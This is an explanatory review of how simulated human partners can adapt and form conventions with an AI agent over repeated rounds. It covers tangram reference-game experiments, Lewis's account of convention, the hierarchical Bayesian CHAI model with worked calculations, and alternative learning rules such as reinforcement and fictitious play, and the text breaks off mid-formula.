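# Simulated human partners that adapt and form conventions with an agent over repeated rounds

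## What is a convention, and when does a simulated partner count as adaptive?

When people interact repeatedly, they shorten their instructions, settle on names for things and divide up the work. After a while, an outsider may not be able to follow them. These changes make it harder to build an AI agent that can cooperate with people. Working with human volunteers is slow and expensive, so developers often train and test such agents with simulated partners, which are programs that stand in for a person. Most of these programs don't change their behavior in response to the agent's past actions. Building one that changes as a person would requires knowing how people change, and much of that knowledge comes from one laboratory task.

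In a repeated reference game, a speaker describes the same items to a listener over many rounds, and the listener picks the item meant. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran a well-known version with tangrams, abstract figures made from the same seven simple shapes. Two students sat on either side of a screen with the same twelve tangrams in different orders. One had to get the other's cards into the right order, and both could talk freely. They did this six times, with a new order each time. In the first round, one speaker described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round this had become "the ice skater", and in the sixth the speaker said only those three words.

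The pair needed a name for the figure, and "the ice skater" was one of many that would have worked. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) points out that tangrams have no standard names, and that two people who see the same silhouette will often describe it very differently.

### Why several good options make a problem

The philosopher David Lewis built his theory of convention on situations like this one, called coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), his account is arguably still the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they end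 up at the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Both going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing plans alone, and so is both going to Fabio's. Because there are two equilibria with equal payoffs, the payoffs don't determine where either diner should go, and each has to predict what the other will do while the other is trying to do the same.

Precedent is one way to solve this coordination problem. If the two met at Luigi's last week, each has some reason to expect the other to go back there, which gives each a reason to go. Each successful meeting strengthens that expectation. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis first defines a convention as a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. His fuller definition adds that people have roughly the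 same preferences about the possible outcomes, and that some incompatible regularity would also have worked if nearly everyone had followed it instead. It also requires all of this to be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A convention can form between just two people. One of Lewis's examples, borrowed from David Hume, is a pair of rowers who fall into a shared rhythm for a few minutes. Lewis admits that this is a peculiar convention but still counts it as one. "The ice skater" is a convention for the same reason.

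Philosophers have attacked almost every clause of the definition. Tyler Burge, for instance, argued that the language of an isolated society would still be conventional even if its members believed it was the only possible language. Such objections matter more when one of the parties is a program, because most simulated partners can hardly be said to have common knowledge of anything. A weaker but still useful definition is that a convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, kept up because each side expects the other to follow it. For a program, "expects" need only mean that it chooses its action based on a prediction of the partner's action, whether the programmer wrote that prediction out or training left it implicit in the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

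Some workable options can also be better than others. In another of Lewis's examples, two people can meet at any of three places, and meeting there is worth 1.5, 1.2 or 1 to each of them. Meeting at the worst place is still an equilibrium, because a person who went to a better place alone would find nobody there.

### What people do over repeated rounds

Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer reported in 1964 that descriptions shorten with repetition. In their standard example, a figure first described as an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand ends up being called "martini". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs measured the effect in eight pairs of students. Speakers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The steepest drop came between the first and second rounds. Pairs stayed accurate, with an error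 rate of only 2%. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) report in *From partners to populations* that descriptions take three to six repetitions to shrink to one or two words, depending on the pair.

Krauss and Weinheimer found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back, so practice alone doesn't explain the shortening. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) examined the role of feedback in a much larger sample of 83 pairs, who played online through a chat box. Each of twelve tangrams was the target six times, and after every trial both players saw which figure the listener had clicked and which one was right. Speakers shortened a description more after a correct click than after an error. The effect was specific to the figure, appearing the next time that figure was the target but not on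 the very next trial, which had a different target. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the older experiments and gives a simulator a specific effect to reproduce.

Speakers also drop words systematically. Between the first and last rounds, the number of pronouns, conjunctions and articles fell by more than 90%, compared with 59% for nouns, and words tended to disappear in whole phrases. The words that remained were disproportionately ones the speaker had used for only one figure. The most distinctive word in the first description of a figure was still there at the end in roughly 24 to 31% of cases, compared with 3 to 7% for a word picked at random. A simulated speaker that deletes words at random could therefore shorten its descriptions as much as people do in each round and still end up with the wrong labels.

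Different pairs end up with different labels. To measure this, Hawkins and colleagues turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. A speaker's successive descriptions of a figure grew more alike over the game, while descriptions from different speakers grew less alike. For one tangram, several pairs settled on "ghost", "flying" or "angel", and many others settled on labels of their own.

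Why they diverge is less clear. Speakers may start with strong personal preferences and use long descriptions only until they are sure that the listener follows. Or they may have no firm preference, try something, and keep what works. The data rule out a strong preference that all speakers share, but little else. Anyone building a simulator still has to choose between these explanations, because the first requires speakers with different preferences, while under the second even identical speakers would diverge through chance in their early choices.

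### What happens when the listener changes

The most demanding finding for a simulator comes from Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*. They put 96 students into groups of three. In each group, a speaker played six rounds with one listener and then six more with a second listener, using the same tangrams. The conditions, with eight groups in each, differed in where the second listener had been during the first game.

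| Where the second listener had been | Words per figure, last round with first listener | Words per figure, first round with second listener |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the speaker, as a silent participant | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| In the next room, watching and listening by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| In the same room, hearing but not seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| In another room, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 |

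With a listener who had missed everything, speakers returned to long descriptions even though they already had a good short label. They also started introducing the figures again with phrases like "someone who looks like", which had almost disappeared by the end of the first game. Nobody tried the shortcut of announcing a label for later use.

Summaries of this experiment, the one in *From partners to populations* included, tend to describe a return to the original long descriptions. The return was in fact partial. These speakers had started at 40.7 words with their first listener, so 30.4 takes them about two thirds of the way back up from 8.2. After that the two games look almost the same, with 19.1 and 18.1 words in the second round and 8.2 and 6.7 in the last. (The even higher figure for people who heard but didn't see probably deserves little weight, since their first round took about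 as long as that of the uninformed listeners.)

Speakers used more words with the listener on the video link than with the silent participant, even though they knew that this listener had seen and heard everything the silent participant had. The difference in word count is of borderline significance in such small groups, but the speakers' phrasing gives stronger evidence of the same split. Speakers apparently go by what they think they share with a particular listener, and having been part of the conversation counts for more than having had access to it.

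This rules out two simple designs. A simulated speaker with one memory for all its partners would use "the ice skater" with a stranger. One that wiped its memory for each new partner would start again at 41 words instead of 30. People apply some of what they learn to new partners and keep some of it specific to one partner. Hierarchical Bayesian models of convention account for this by representing beliefs about each partner separately from beliefs about the community as a whole.

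### Policy, best response and self-play

*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game that shows when players need a convention. Two players each pull one of four levers at the same time, and they score a point if they both pull the same good lever. In situation A, only the first lever is good. In situation B, the second and fourth levers are both good, so the players need a convention for which one to pull.

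A policy gives the probability that a player takes each action in each state of the task. A player whose policy is "first lever in A, second lever in B" is following one of the two sensible conventions. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given partner or set of partners. If a partner always pulls the fourth lever in B, the best response is to pull the fourth lever there too. Suppose instead that 60% of partners always pull the second lever in B and 40% always pull the fourth, and the agent can't tell which kind it has met. The best response is then to start with the second lever and, if that fails, switch to the fourth for good, which loses one point with the 40% and none with the others.

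In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. The copies usually settle on one of the good levers in B, but which one depends on chance during training. They then score perfectly together. If the agent is paired with somebody who settled on the other lever, it scores nothing in situation B until one of them switches.

### Stationary and adaptive partners

Suppose a partner takes action a with probability p(a | s, h), where s is the current state of the task and h is the record of earlier rounds with the agent. The partner is stationary if this probability is the same for all histories of equal length, and adaptive if, in at least some states, it depends on what happened in those rounds. The histories must be of equal length because a partner's behaviour can change with the round number alone. For example, a simulated speaker that dropped five words every round, whatever the listener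 clicked, would be stationary even though its descriptions would shorten along a convincingly human curve.

The simplest partner reacts only to the current state. It may step aside when the agent comes close or hand over a tool when the agent needs one, but earlier rounds don't change how it responds. The partners in Shih and colleagues' formal model are of this kind. Each uses a fixed function to choose an action based on the state and the values of the available actions. Such partners are stationary, however much they differ from one another. The "adaptive" in the paper's title refers to the agent, which learns each partner's convention.

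A partner with frozen weights can also be adaptive if earlier rounds with the agent change how it behaves, wherever the program stores those rounds. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated listener of this kind to train a model that describes images. The listener is a neural network whose weights stay fixed, but its input includes the target, description and guess from every earlier trial of the game, so the same words can lead to a different guess in round five than in round one. People often miss that such a partner is adaptive because "frozen" sounds like "unchanging", and because one can always redefine the state to include the history, so that the partner formally reacts only to the state. Access to the history isn't enough to make a partner adaptive, however. Vaduguru and colleagues cite work from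 2024 and 2025 in which off-the-shelf models had the whole conversation in their input but kept giving descriptions of the same length.

Finally, some partners' weights change during the interaction. Vaduguru and colleagues contrast their own approach with one from 2020 that updates a model's weights this way. Such a partner is also adaptive if the updates come from rounds with the agent and change what the partner does. Deleting the record returns a partner with frozen weights to its starting point, but a partner with updated weights carries what it learned from one agent into its games with the next, unless somebody restores the old weights.

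The same program can be adaptive at one time and stationary at another. During self-play both copies are usually still learning, so over the whole of training each is an adaptive partner to the other. Once the developer freezes one copy and uses it to test a new agent, that copy is stationary unless it remembers earlier rounds. In the lever game, this difference can affect which strategy works. Switching levers after a miss was the best response to the fixed crowd, but if the partner also switches after a miss, the two players swap levers and keep missing for as long as both follow the rule.

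## How does a hierarchical Bayesian partner form a convention?

The two lever players who kept missing each other were reacting to their own last move, and neither estimated what the other would do next. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins and colleagues build a model around such an estimate, called Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference (CHAI). A CHAI agent assigns a probability to each lexicon its partner might have, where a lexicon maps words to the objects they refer to. The agent then speaks or listens in the way that should work best given those probabilities, sees how the round went, and updates them by Bayes' rule. When two such agents play together, each learns from the other's choices and a convention forms.

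The model is "hierarchical" because the agent holds beliefs at two levels, one about each partner and one about the community the partners come from. The community level only matters once partners change, so the one-partner case comes first.

### How the speaker chooses words

CHAI extends the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models in which speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. Take a speaker who knows the listener's lexicon, φ, and wants to refer to an object o with an utterance u. This speaker imagines a literal listener, who picks at random among the objects that u is true of in φ. Let L₀(o | u, φ) be the probability that this literal listener picks o. The value of the utterance to the speaker is then

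U(u; o, φ) = (1 − w) · ln L₀(o | u, φ) − w · c(u)

The first term measures informativeness. It is 0 if the literal listener is certain to pick the target and becomes very negative as the probability of picking the target approaches 0. The second term penalizes the effort of speaking, c(u), which is the number of words in the utterance in these simulations. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much brevity matters to the speaker relative to being understood.

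A real speaker doesn't know the listener's lexicon. Researchers call this lexical uncertainty, and CHAI handles it by averaging the value of each utterance over all the lexicons the partner might have:

S(u | o) ∝ exp( α · Σ P(φ) · U(u; o, φ) )

P(φ) is the speaker's current probability that the partner has lexicon φ, and the sum runs over all possible lexicons. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the scores still need scaling to add up to 1. S(u | o) is the resulting probability that the speaker says u. The number α sets how reliably the speaker chooses the utterance with the highest average value. When α is 0 the choice is random, and when α is high the speaker almost always chooses that utterance.

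The listener reasons in the other direction, from the words to the object that would have led a speaker to use them:

L(o | u) ∝ exp( α · Σ P(φ) · ln S₁(u | o, φ) )

L(o | u) is the probability that the listener picks o given u, and P(φ) now stands for the listener's beliefs about the speaker's lexicon. S₁(u | o, φ) is the probability that a speaker who knew that φ was the shared lexicon would choose u for o. This probability is proportional to exp(α · U(u; o, φ)).

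### Why two words beat one at first

These formulas are enough to explain why descriptions start long. Suppose there are two objects, a square and a circle, and the speaker wants the listener to pick the square. Two words are available, and the speaker thinks each has a probability of 0.55 of meaning "square" to this listener and 0.45 of meaning "circle". The cost weight w is 0.24, as in the simulations. If the listener ends up with a false belief, the square still gets a probability of 0.01. (That 0.01, like the 0.9 used further on, is an illustrative value and not a result from the paper.)

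With one word, the average informativeness is 0.55 · ln 1 + 0.45 · ln 0.01, or about −2.07. Multiplying this by 0.76 and subtracting 0.24 for the word gives a value of −1.815.

There are three cases when the two words are used together. In one, the words contradict each other in the listener's lexicon, and the model has the listener ignore them and guess.

| What the words mean to the listener | Probability | Chance the listener picks the square |
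|---|---|---|
| Both mean "square" | 0.3025 | 1 |
| One means "square", the other "circle" | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Both mean "circle" | 0.2025 | 0.01 |

The average informativeness is now about −1.28. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 0.48 for two words gives −1.450, so using both words beats using one by about 0.37. The second word helps mainly because it often turns what would have been a false belief into confusion, which lowers the speaker's score much less.

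If each word has a 0.9 probability of meaning "square" after some successful rounds, a one-word message has a value of −0.590 and a two-word message has a value of −0.610. The shorter message is better by about 0.02, so the speaker can drop the other word.

If the probability p is the same for both words, the advantage of the longer description is 2.45 · p(1 − p) − 0.24, which reaches zero at about p = 0.89. The coefficient 2.45 depends on how often a misled listener would still pick the square. If that is a quarter of the time, the coefficient falls to zero and the speaker never has a reason to use two words.

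The speaker has to average the value of an utterance over lexicons, as in the formula for S, which is easy to get wrong when programming this. Hawkins and colleagues also discuss a version that first averages the listener's chance of picking the target and then takes the logarithm, which they think could produce the same phenomena in principle. It couldn't in this example, because one word and two words both give the listener about a 0.55 chance of picking the square, so the speaker would be penalized for the second word and gain nothing.

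### What each side learns from a round

At the end of a round both players see the target, the words and the object that the listener chose. Let Dₖ be the record of all rounds with partner k, and φₖ that partner's lexicon. Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

P(φₖ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ)

P(φₖ) is the belief before the game, and P(Dₖ | φₖ) is the probability of the record if the partner had lexicon φₖ. The speaker and listener calculate P(Dₖ | φₖ) differently. The speaker uses L₀, the chance that a literal listener with that lexicon would have picked the object its partner picked. The listener uses S₁, the chance that a speaker with that lexicon would have chosen the words its partner used for the target.

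Because of this difference, the listener can learn about words that nobody said. If the speaker uses word 2 for the circle, word 1 probably doesn't mean "circle", since a speaker with two words for the circle would have used word 1 about half the time.

It also means the two players learn different things from a mistake. Say the speaker uses word 1 for the square and the listener picks the circle. The speaker now has evidence that word 1 means "circle" to this listener. The listener has just seen that the target was the square, and so has evidence that word 1 means "square" to this speaker and that word 2 probably means "circle". If the square comes up again, the speaker will tend to try word 2, the listener will tend to pick the circle, and they will miss again. The lever players had much the same problem, but CHAI agents choose partly at random, so they can break the pattern.

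Forgetting gives them another. CHAI weights each round by its age:

ln P(Dₖ | φₖ) = Σ βᵗ · ln P(round t | φₖ)

Here t counts back from the latest round, which has t = 0, and β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.8, the value in most of the simulations, a round from five rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. (The paper prints βᵗ as a multiplier in front of each probability. A multiplier would cancel out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, so the weight has to act as an exponent, which is what the sum of logarithms above amounts to.)

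At this setting, the combined weight of all past rounds never exceeds that of five fresh rounds, however long the game. The partner can therefore abandon an old convention quickly, perhaps more quickly than a person would. Hawkins and colleagues motivate the decay with the finding that human forgetting follows a power law, but βᵗ falls exponentially, which is faster in the long run.

In the square and circle example, one correct pick after the two-word description raises each word's probability from 0.55 to 0.77. With β at 0.8, the probability passes 0.9 after four correct picks in a row. In the paper's walk-through, which also keeps the same target on every trial, the speaker first uses a single word on the fifth trial.

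### One partner: early chance events and shorter descriptions

In Simulation 1.1, two agents communicate about two objects using two single words, so length plays no role. Each word is initially equally likely to mean either object. The agents play 30 trials and swap roles every two trials. Hawkins and colleagues ran this simulation 1,000 times with α = 8 and β = 0.8. The first word and the first pick are guesses, but accuracy rises over the game and pairs settle on stable meanings.

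The meanings the two agents settled on depended heavily on the first trial. When the listener happened to guess right, both agents learned from the same data and quickly converged on a lexicon that fit it. If word 1 succeeded for the circle, it went on to mean "circle". When the listener guessed wrong, the meanings depended on later choices. All the agents started with identical beliefs, so the differences between runs came entirely from chance. Chance is therefore enough to make pairs settle on different meanings, although this doesn't show that it is why human pairs do.

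The results depended on how quickly the partner forgot earlier rounds, which β controls. With β close to 1, accuracy rose quickly but levelled off short of perfect, because the partner still gave weight to early misunderstandings. When β was too low, the latest round could outweigh all the earlier ones, and no shared history built up.

Human conventions are less arbitrary than those of Simulation 1.1. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) showed descriptions from old reference games to people who hadn't taken part. In the first test of this kind, they picked the right tangram out of twelve 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. They tended to do slightly worse on last-round descriptions than on first-round ones. A simulated person should therefore start with a prior that favors names that fit the picture. An even prior would make the choice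 of names depend too much on chance, and could teach an agent that any label is as good as any other.

In Simulation 1.2, descriptions can vary in length. There are still two objects, but the speaker now has four words and can combine them in pairs. Two of the words start with a 0.55 probability of meaning one object, and the other two start with the same probability of meaning the other object. Across 1,000 runs, the average description fell from about 1.5 words in the first block of trials to about 1 in the last. With a larger penalty per word, the speaker is less likely to use two words even at the start.

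The hand calculation predicts a longer first message than this. At α = 8, an advantage of 0.37 makes the pair of words about 19 times as likely as either word alone, which would put the average length close to two words. The calculation gets the direction of the effect right but predicts its size poorly. The simulation isn't meant to produce realistic sizes. People in the classic experiments went from dozens of words to a handful, and Hawkins and colleagues say they were after qualitative patterns, not exact fits to data.

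Other theories have trouble explaining why descriptions get shorter. If speakers repeated whatever words were fresh in their minds, they would settle on the same long description. Simple reinforcement rules, which make an utterance more likely after it succeeds, would also reinforce the long description. In CHAI, by contrast, success with a long description is evidence about each of its parts.

### Carrying a convention over to a new partner

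The belief the agent brings to a new game, P(φₖ), comes from the community level. Let Θ stand for how the community uses words: for each word, the share of people who use it for each object. After playing with partner k, the agent updates both levels together:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

P(Θ) is the agent's prior belief about the community, and P(φₖ | Θ) is the probability that a member of a community described by Θ has lexicon φₖ. The agent gets its belief about partner k alone by summing the probabilities over all possible Θ. It gets its belief about the community by summing over all the lexicons its partners might have, using the records of every partner so far. It then starts from this belief about the community when it meets a new partner.

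For the simulations, Hawkins and colleagues fill in the two levels like this:

φₖ(u) ~ Categorical(Θᵤ)

Θᵤ ~ Dirichlet(λ · m)

In the first line, partner k's meaning for word u is a single random draw from the community's shares for that word, Θᵤ. The second line represents the agent's uncertainty about those shares with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to 1. The agent's best guess at the average shares is m, and λ sets how much it expects people to differ. With a small λ, the agent expects nearly everyone to agree on what a word means, whatever that turns out to be, and with a large λ, it expects usage to be split roughly according to m. In the simulations, λ is 2 and m is slightly uncertain, with a weak bias for each word.

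In a simplified case, m is split evenly between two objects and the agent is sure how each earlier partner used a word. If all n earlier partners used it for the square, the probability that the next one will too is (n + λ/2)/(n + λ). With λ = 2, this is 0.67 after one partner, 0.75 after two and 0.80 after three. With λ = 20, one partner would raise it only from 0.50 to 0.52, because the agent would treat almost everything it learned as specific to that partner.

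With these numbers, the earlier formula shows why descriptions get longer when a new listener arrives. At 0.67, two words still have an advantage of about 0.30 over one, so the speaker goes back to a longer description even if the short one worked perfectly with the last partner. At 0.80, the advantage falls to 0.15, and the speaker is more willing to try the short label with a new listener.

Simulation 2.1 compares this design, which statisticians call partial pooling, with two simpler ones: complete pooling, where an agent has one lexicon for everybody, and no pooling, where it starts from scratch with each partner. Hawkins and colleagues simulated 48 networks for each design. Each network had four agents, and each agent played eight trials with each of the other three in turn.

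| Design | First description for a new partner | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | Stays short | Drops within pairs from 99% to 85% when partners change |
| No pooling | Returns to about the same length every time | Stays near chance between agents who aren't currently paired |
| Partial pooling | Long again at the first change, then shorter with later partners | Rises between agents who aren't paired, with no loss within pairs |

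A model with this many adjustable parameters could succeed only because of a lucky setting, so the researchers varied α, w and β over a large grid. They looked for two effects: longer descriptions right after a change of partner, and shorter first descriptions by the last partner. Only the partial-pooling model consistently produced both. The complete-pooling model failed to produce the first effect at nearly every setting, and the no-pooling model failed to produce the second.

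An earlier version of the model, in *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020), used a number for how well each word fits each object instead of an all-or-nothing lexicon. The speaker's partners were also new to the task, whereas in Simulation 2.1 every partner has been learning too. Speakers carried their labels over to new partners in a similar way, so the result doesn't seem to need a closed group whose members teach one another.

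### The experiment with 92 people

Hawkins and colleagues then ran almost the same design with people. They recruited 92 participants online and split them into 23 groups of four. Each participant played 16 trials with each of the other three in turn, always with the same four tangrams. Players typed into a chat box, swapped roles after each block of four trials, and saw a colored avatar that identified their current partner. Before each change of partner, they saw a notice that they were about to meet someone new.

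Three regressions on the logarithm of description length tested the model's predictions, and all three supported them (each p < 0.001).

- Within a game, descriptions became shorter with each repetition (b = −0.19, or about 17% fewer words each time).
- When the partner changed, they became longer again (b = 0.43, or about 54% more words).
- The very first descriptions for each new partner became shorter from one partner to the next (b = −0.20, or about 18% fewer words).

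Only the third result separates partial pooling from no pooling, and it has an obvious alternative explanation. People may simply get better at describing tangrams. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a no-pooling model with an added practice effect would show the same decline. Their best evidence against this explanation is that, within each group of four, players who weren't currently paired came to use more of the same words as the experiment went on, while different groups settled on different words. Practice alone wouldn't make each group converge on its own labels. However, the measure of agreement was lenient, since two descriptions counted as agreeing if they shared a single word, excluding common ones like "the".

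The jump in length at each change of partner is the main evidence against complete pooling. Complete pooling also predicts a drop in agreement within pairs between the first partner and the second, but agreement did not drop significantly (p = 0.51). With 23 groups, this result is better evidence against a large drop than against a small one.

Later work strengthens part of the case. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025), 151 pairs played a game in which five tangrams were targets in every block and five others were targets only once. Accuracy, brevity and speed all improved much more for the repeated tangrams, so general practice with the task can't account for the improvement within a pair. Nobody seems to have run the matching control across changes of partner.

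The experiment also provides little evidence about how people decide who belongs to a community. CHAI, as described so far, assumes that all partners come from the same community. *Respect the code* adds a middle level to the model for partners' communities, which the agent has to infer. Its central claim is that speakers expect a new convention to hold within a social group but not across groups. A simulator of people who work in several teams would probably need that level.

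### What the words have to distinguish

The objects in view also affect which conventions form. In Simulation 3.1, the agents saw two of four squares at a time and had eight words. Each word could mean one particular square, any square of a given color (such as "blue square"), any square at all, or nothing. In one condition the two squares always had the same color and differed only in shade, and in the other they always had different colors. By the end of 400 runs, 79% of words in the first condition had narrowed to a single object, compared with 9% in the second.

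People did something similar. Hawkins and colleagues analyzed 127 pairs who sent each other invented words such as "niwa" to pick out one of several shapes. The most common final vocabulary was eight specific words for pairs who had to make fine distinctions, and four general ones for pairs who never did. But when fine distinctions were necessary, people took longer to coordinate than the simulated agents. The researchers suggest this is because of limits on memory or motivation that the model leaves out. An agent trained with CHAI partners might therefore act as if real people learn conventions faster than they do.

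### CHAI as a program

A developer using the model as a simulated partner needs to know what the program stores and when it erases that information. The paper gives the loop for a single trial, and the rest can be derived from the two levels of belief.

1. *Create a simulated person.* Set α, w, β and λ, and choose the starting belief about the community, P(Θ). Hawkins and colleagues gave all their agents the same starting belief. To represent people with different preferences, sample different leanings for each simulated person.
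2. *Meet a new partner.* Open an empty record Dₖ. Derive the starting belief about this partner's lexicon from the current belief about the community.
3. *Play a round.* As speaker, score every possible description and sample one from S(u | o). As listener, score every object and sample one from L(o | u).
4. *Learn from the round.* Add the target, the words and the listener's choice to Dₖ. Recalculate the belief about this partner, counting older rounds less, and then the belief about the community.
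5. *Change partners.* Keep the old record and the belief about the community, and go back to step 2. If an earlier partner returns, reopen that partner's record instead.
6. *Replace the simulated person.* Erase all records, restore the original P(Θ) and start again at step 1.

A program like this is an adaptive partner with fixed settings. Everything it learns is in the records, so its beliefs can always be recalculated from them.

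The last two steps are easy to confuse when training an agent. If a simulated person keeps its belief about the community over thousands of games with the agent, it will come to expect everybody to talk like the agent. The agent would then seem to get better at coordinating with strangers, even though it had never met any. Erasing all of the person's beliefs after every game would mean that the agent never meets someone with habits learned from other partners. Having each simulated person play with several partners before erasing its beliefs avoids both problems.

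### Why the model doesn't scale

Step 4 is the weak point because the program has to consider every possible lexicon. If each word means exactly one object, the number of lexicons is the number of objects to the power of the number of words. Two objects and two words give 2² = 4 lexicons, and the four words of Simulation 1.2 give 2⁴ = 16. The paper gives the number as objects times words, which is right for two of each but not in general. Four tangrams and ten words give about a million lexicons. The twelve tangrams of the classic task and twenty words give about 4 × 10²¹, and real speakers have tens of thousands of words.

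In Simulations 1.1 and 1.2, Hawkins and colleagues calculated the probabilities exactly by going through every lexicon. In later simulations, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates the probabilities by drawing a sample of likely lexicons. Even with this approximation, they could give the model only 8 words, while people in the experiment with invented words had 16.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a method from 2020 that replaces the lexicon with the weights of a neural network, which can handle ordinary language and real images. The method reduces the belief about the community to a single set of starting weights, and the agent learns about a partner by making a fixed number of small adjustments to them. This loses the spread in the community belief, which is the agent's knowledge of which words people tend to disagree about. In CHAI, a speaker uses that knowledge to judge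 when a stranger needs the longer description.

More computing power wouldn't fix the model's assumption that each word refers to particular objects. Before and after the game, Ji and colleagues asked their pairs to describe another twenty tangrams that the partners never discussed. The partners' descriptions of these tangrams were more alike after the game, though only by about 0.03 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Labels carried over more to tangrams that looked more like the ones in the game, but there was only mixed evidence that the partners' descriptions of those tangrams also converged more. A simulated person who links "ice skater" only to one figure would be no better prepared for a similar one, so the assumption can't explain even a small increase.

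A vision-language model, a neural network that scores how well a text fits an image, could supply both the missing similarities and more sensible starting beliefs. Boyce and colleagues tested one such model, CLIP, on the descriptions from their games. It chose the right tangram 31% of the time without further training, and 55% with a small extra network trained on such descriptions. Its probabilities correlated only modestly with the accuracy of human outsiders (r = 0.33), so it would roughly approximate which names people find natural.

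### Has anyone trained an agent against it?

Searches turned up no published agent that learned to coordinate by playing with CHAI partners, so the evidence for the model concerns how well it reproduces human patterns. Whether it makes a good training partner is an open question.

The closest case is the speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained with a frozen listener. The listener reads the record of the current game but no others, so it has nothing like CHAI's belief about a community. It also has no explicit lexicon.

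*Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (Bills, Blaylock and Archibald, 2024) describes agents for Codenames, a game of one-word clues, that use Bayes' rule to infer which type of partner they have. The possible types differ in what they take words to mean and in how deeply they reason about the other player. These agents did better than others when word meanings were uncertain. Here the agent infers its partner's lexicon, whereas a CHAI partner would be inferring the agent's lexicon at the same time.

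Other simulated partners are based on different human traits. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give partners slow reactions and limited perception, and train agents with them in a modified version of the video game Lunar Lander. The paper reports preliminary evidence that these partners play more like people than unconstrained partners do.

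The computation needed for inference probably explains some of the gap, since training an agent usually takes a very large number of games and a CHAI partner has to update its beliefs after every round. But a small test would need little computation, because four objects and six words give only 4,096 lexicons, and a program can go through all of them each round. That would be enough to compare an agent trained with CHAI partners to one trained with partners that never learn.

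## What other learning rules can a simulated person follow?

A CHAI partner needs a lot of computation to weigh every possible lexicon after every round. Economists, psychologists and roboticists have proposed rules for how people change over repeated rounds that need much less. Most of these rules describe a choice between a few actions, such as which lever to pull, rather than the wording of a description, so the lever game is a convenient test case. In its situation B, two players score a point if they both pull the second lever or both pull the fourth.

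### Repeating what worked

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, proposed a rule in which a player has a propensity qₖ for each action k. If the player takes action k and receives a payoff of x, the propensity becomes

qₖ + x

and all the others stay the same. The probability of choosing an action is its share of the total, qₖ / Σ qⱼ. The player doesn't need to know what the partner did, only how well the round went.

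The rule reproduces two well-established findings about how people and animals learn. They repeat choices that led to good outcomes, and they learn quickly at first and then more slowly. If both levers start with a propensity of 1, the first success with the second lever raises the probability of choosing it from 0.50 to 0.67, while the twenty-first raises it only from 0.955 to 0.957.

Roth and Erev compared the rule with behavior in three games. In one, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 1,000 tokens, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In all four countries studied, the proposer's most common first-round demand was 500. By the tenth round it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but had risen to 600 in Israel. When Roth and Erev gave the rule starting propensities that matched each country's early choices, its predictions diverged in much the same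 way. Anyone using this rule in a simulator should therefore choose the starting propensities as carefully as the rule itself.

In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) examined all the experiments they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium requires players to randomize. Even a reinforcement rule with one adjustable parameter predicted behavior better than the equilibrium did, and adding forgetting and experimentation improved its predictions. But players of these games don't have several equilibria to choose between, so the results are only indirect evidence about partners who form conventions.

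### Counting what the partner did

In fictitious play, a player counts how often the partner has taken each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities, and plays the best response to them. If the agent has pulled the fourth lever in six of ten rounds, the simulated person pulls the fourth lever. The person assumes the agent has fixed habits, even if the agent is adapting too.

This rule requires more information than reinforcement does. Roth and Erev rejected it for their games because a player whose offer is refused can't see which other offers the partner would have accepted. Speakers in a reference game likewise see how the listener responds to "the ice skater", but not how the listener would have responded to another label.

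*Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* combines the two rules. A player credits the chosen action with its full payoff and every other action with a fraction δ of the payoff it would have earned. With suitable settings for forgetting, δ = 0 gives reinforcement and δ = 1 gives a form of fictitious play. Estimates from three sets of experimental data put δ at around 0.5, and the mixture generally fit better than either pure rule. People seem to learn from the payoffs of actions they didn't choose, but to give them less weight than the payoffs they received.

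### Remembering similar episodes

Instance-based learning treats a decision as a search through memory. Each memory, or instance, contains a situation, the action taken and its outcome. According to the formulas in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (Chen, Chirra and colleagues, 2024), instance i has an activation of

Aᵢ = ln( Σ (t − t′)⁻ᵈ ) + similarity to the current situation + noise

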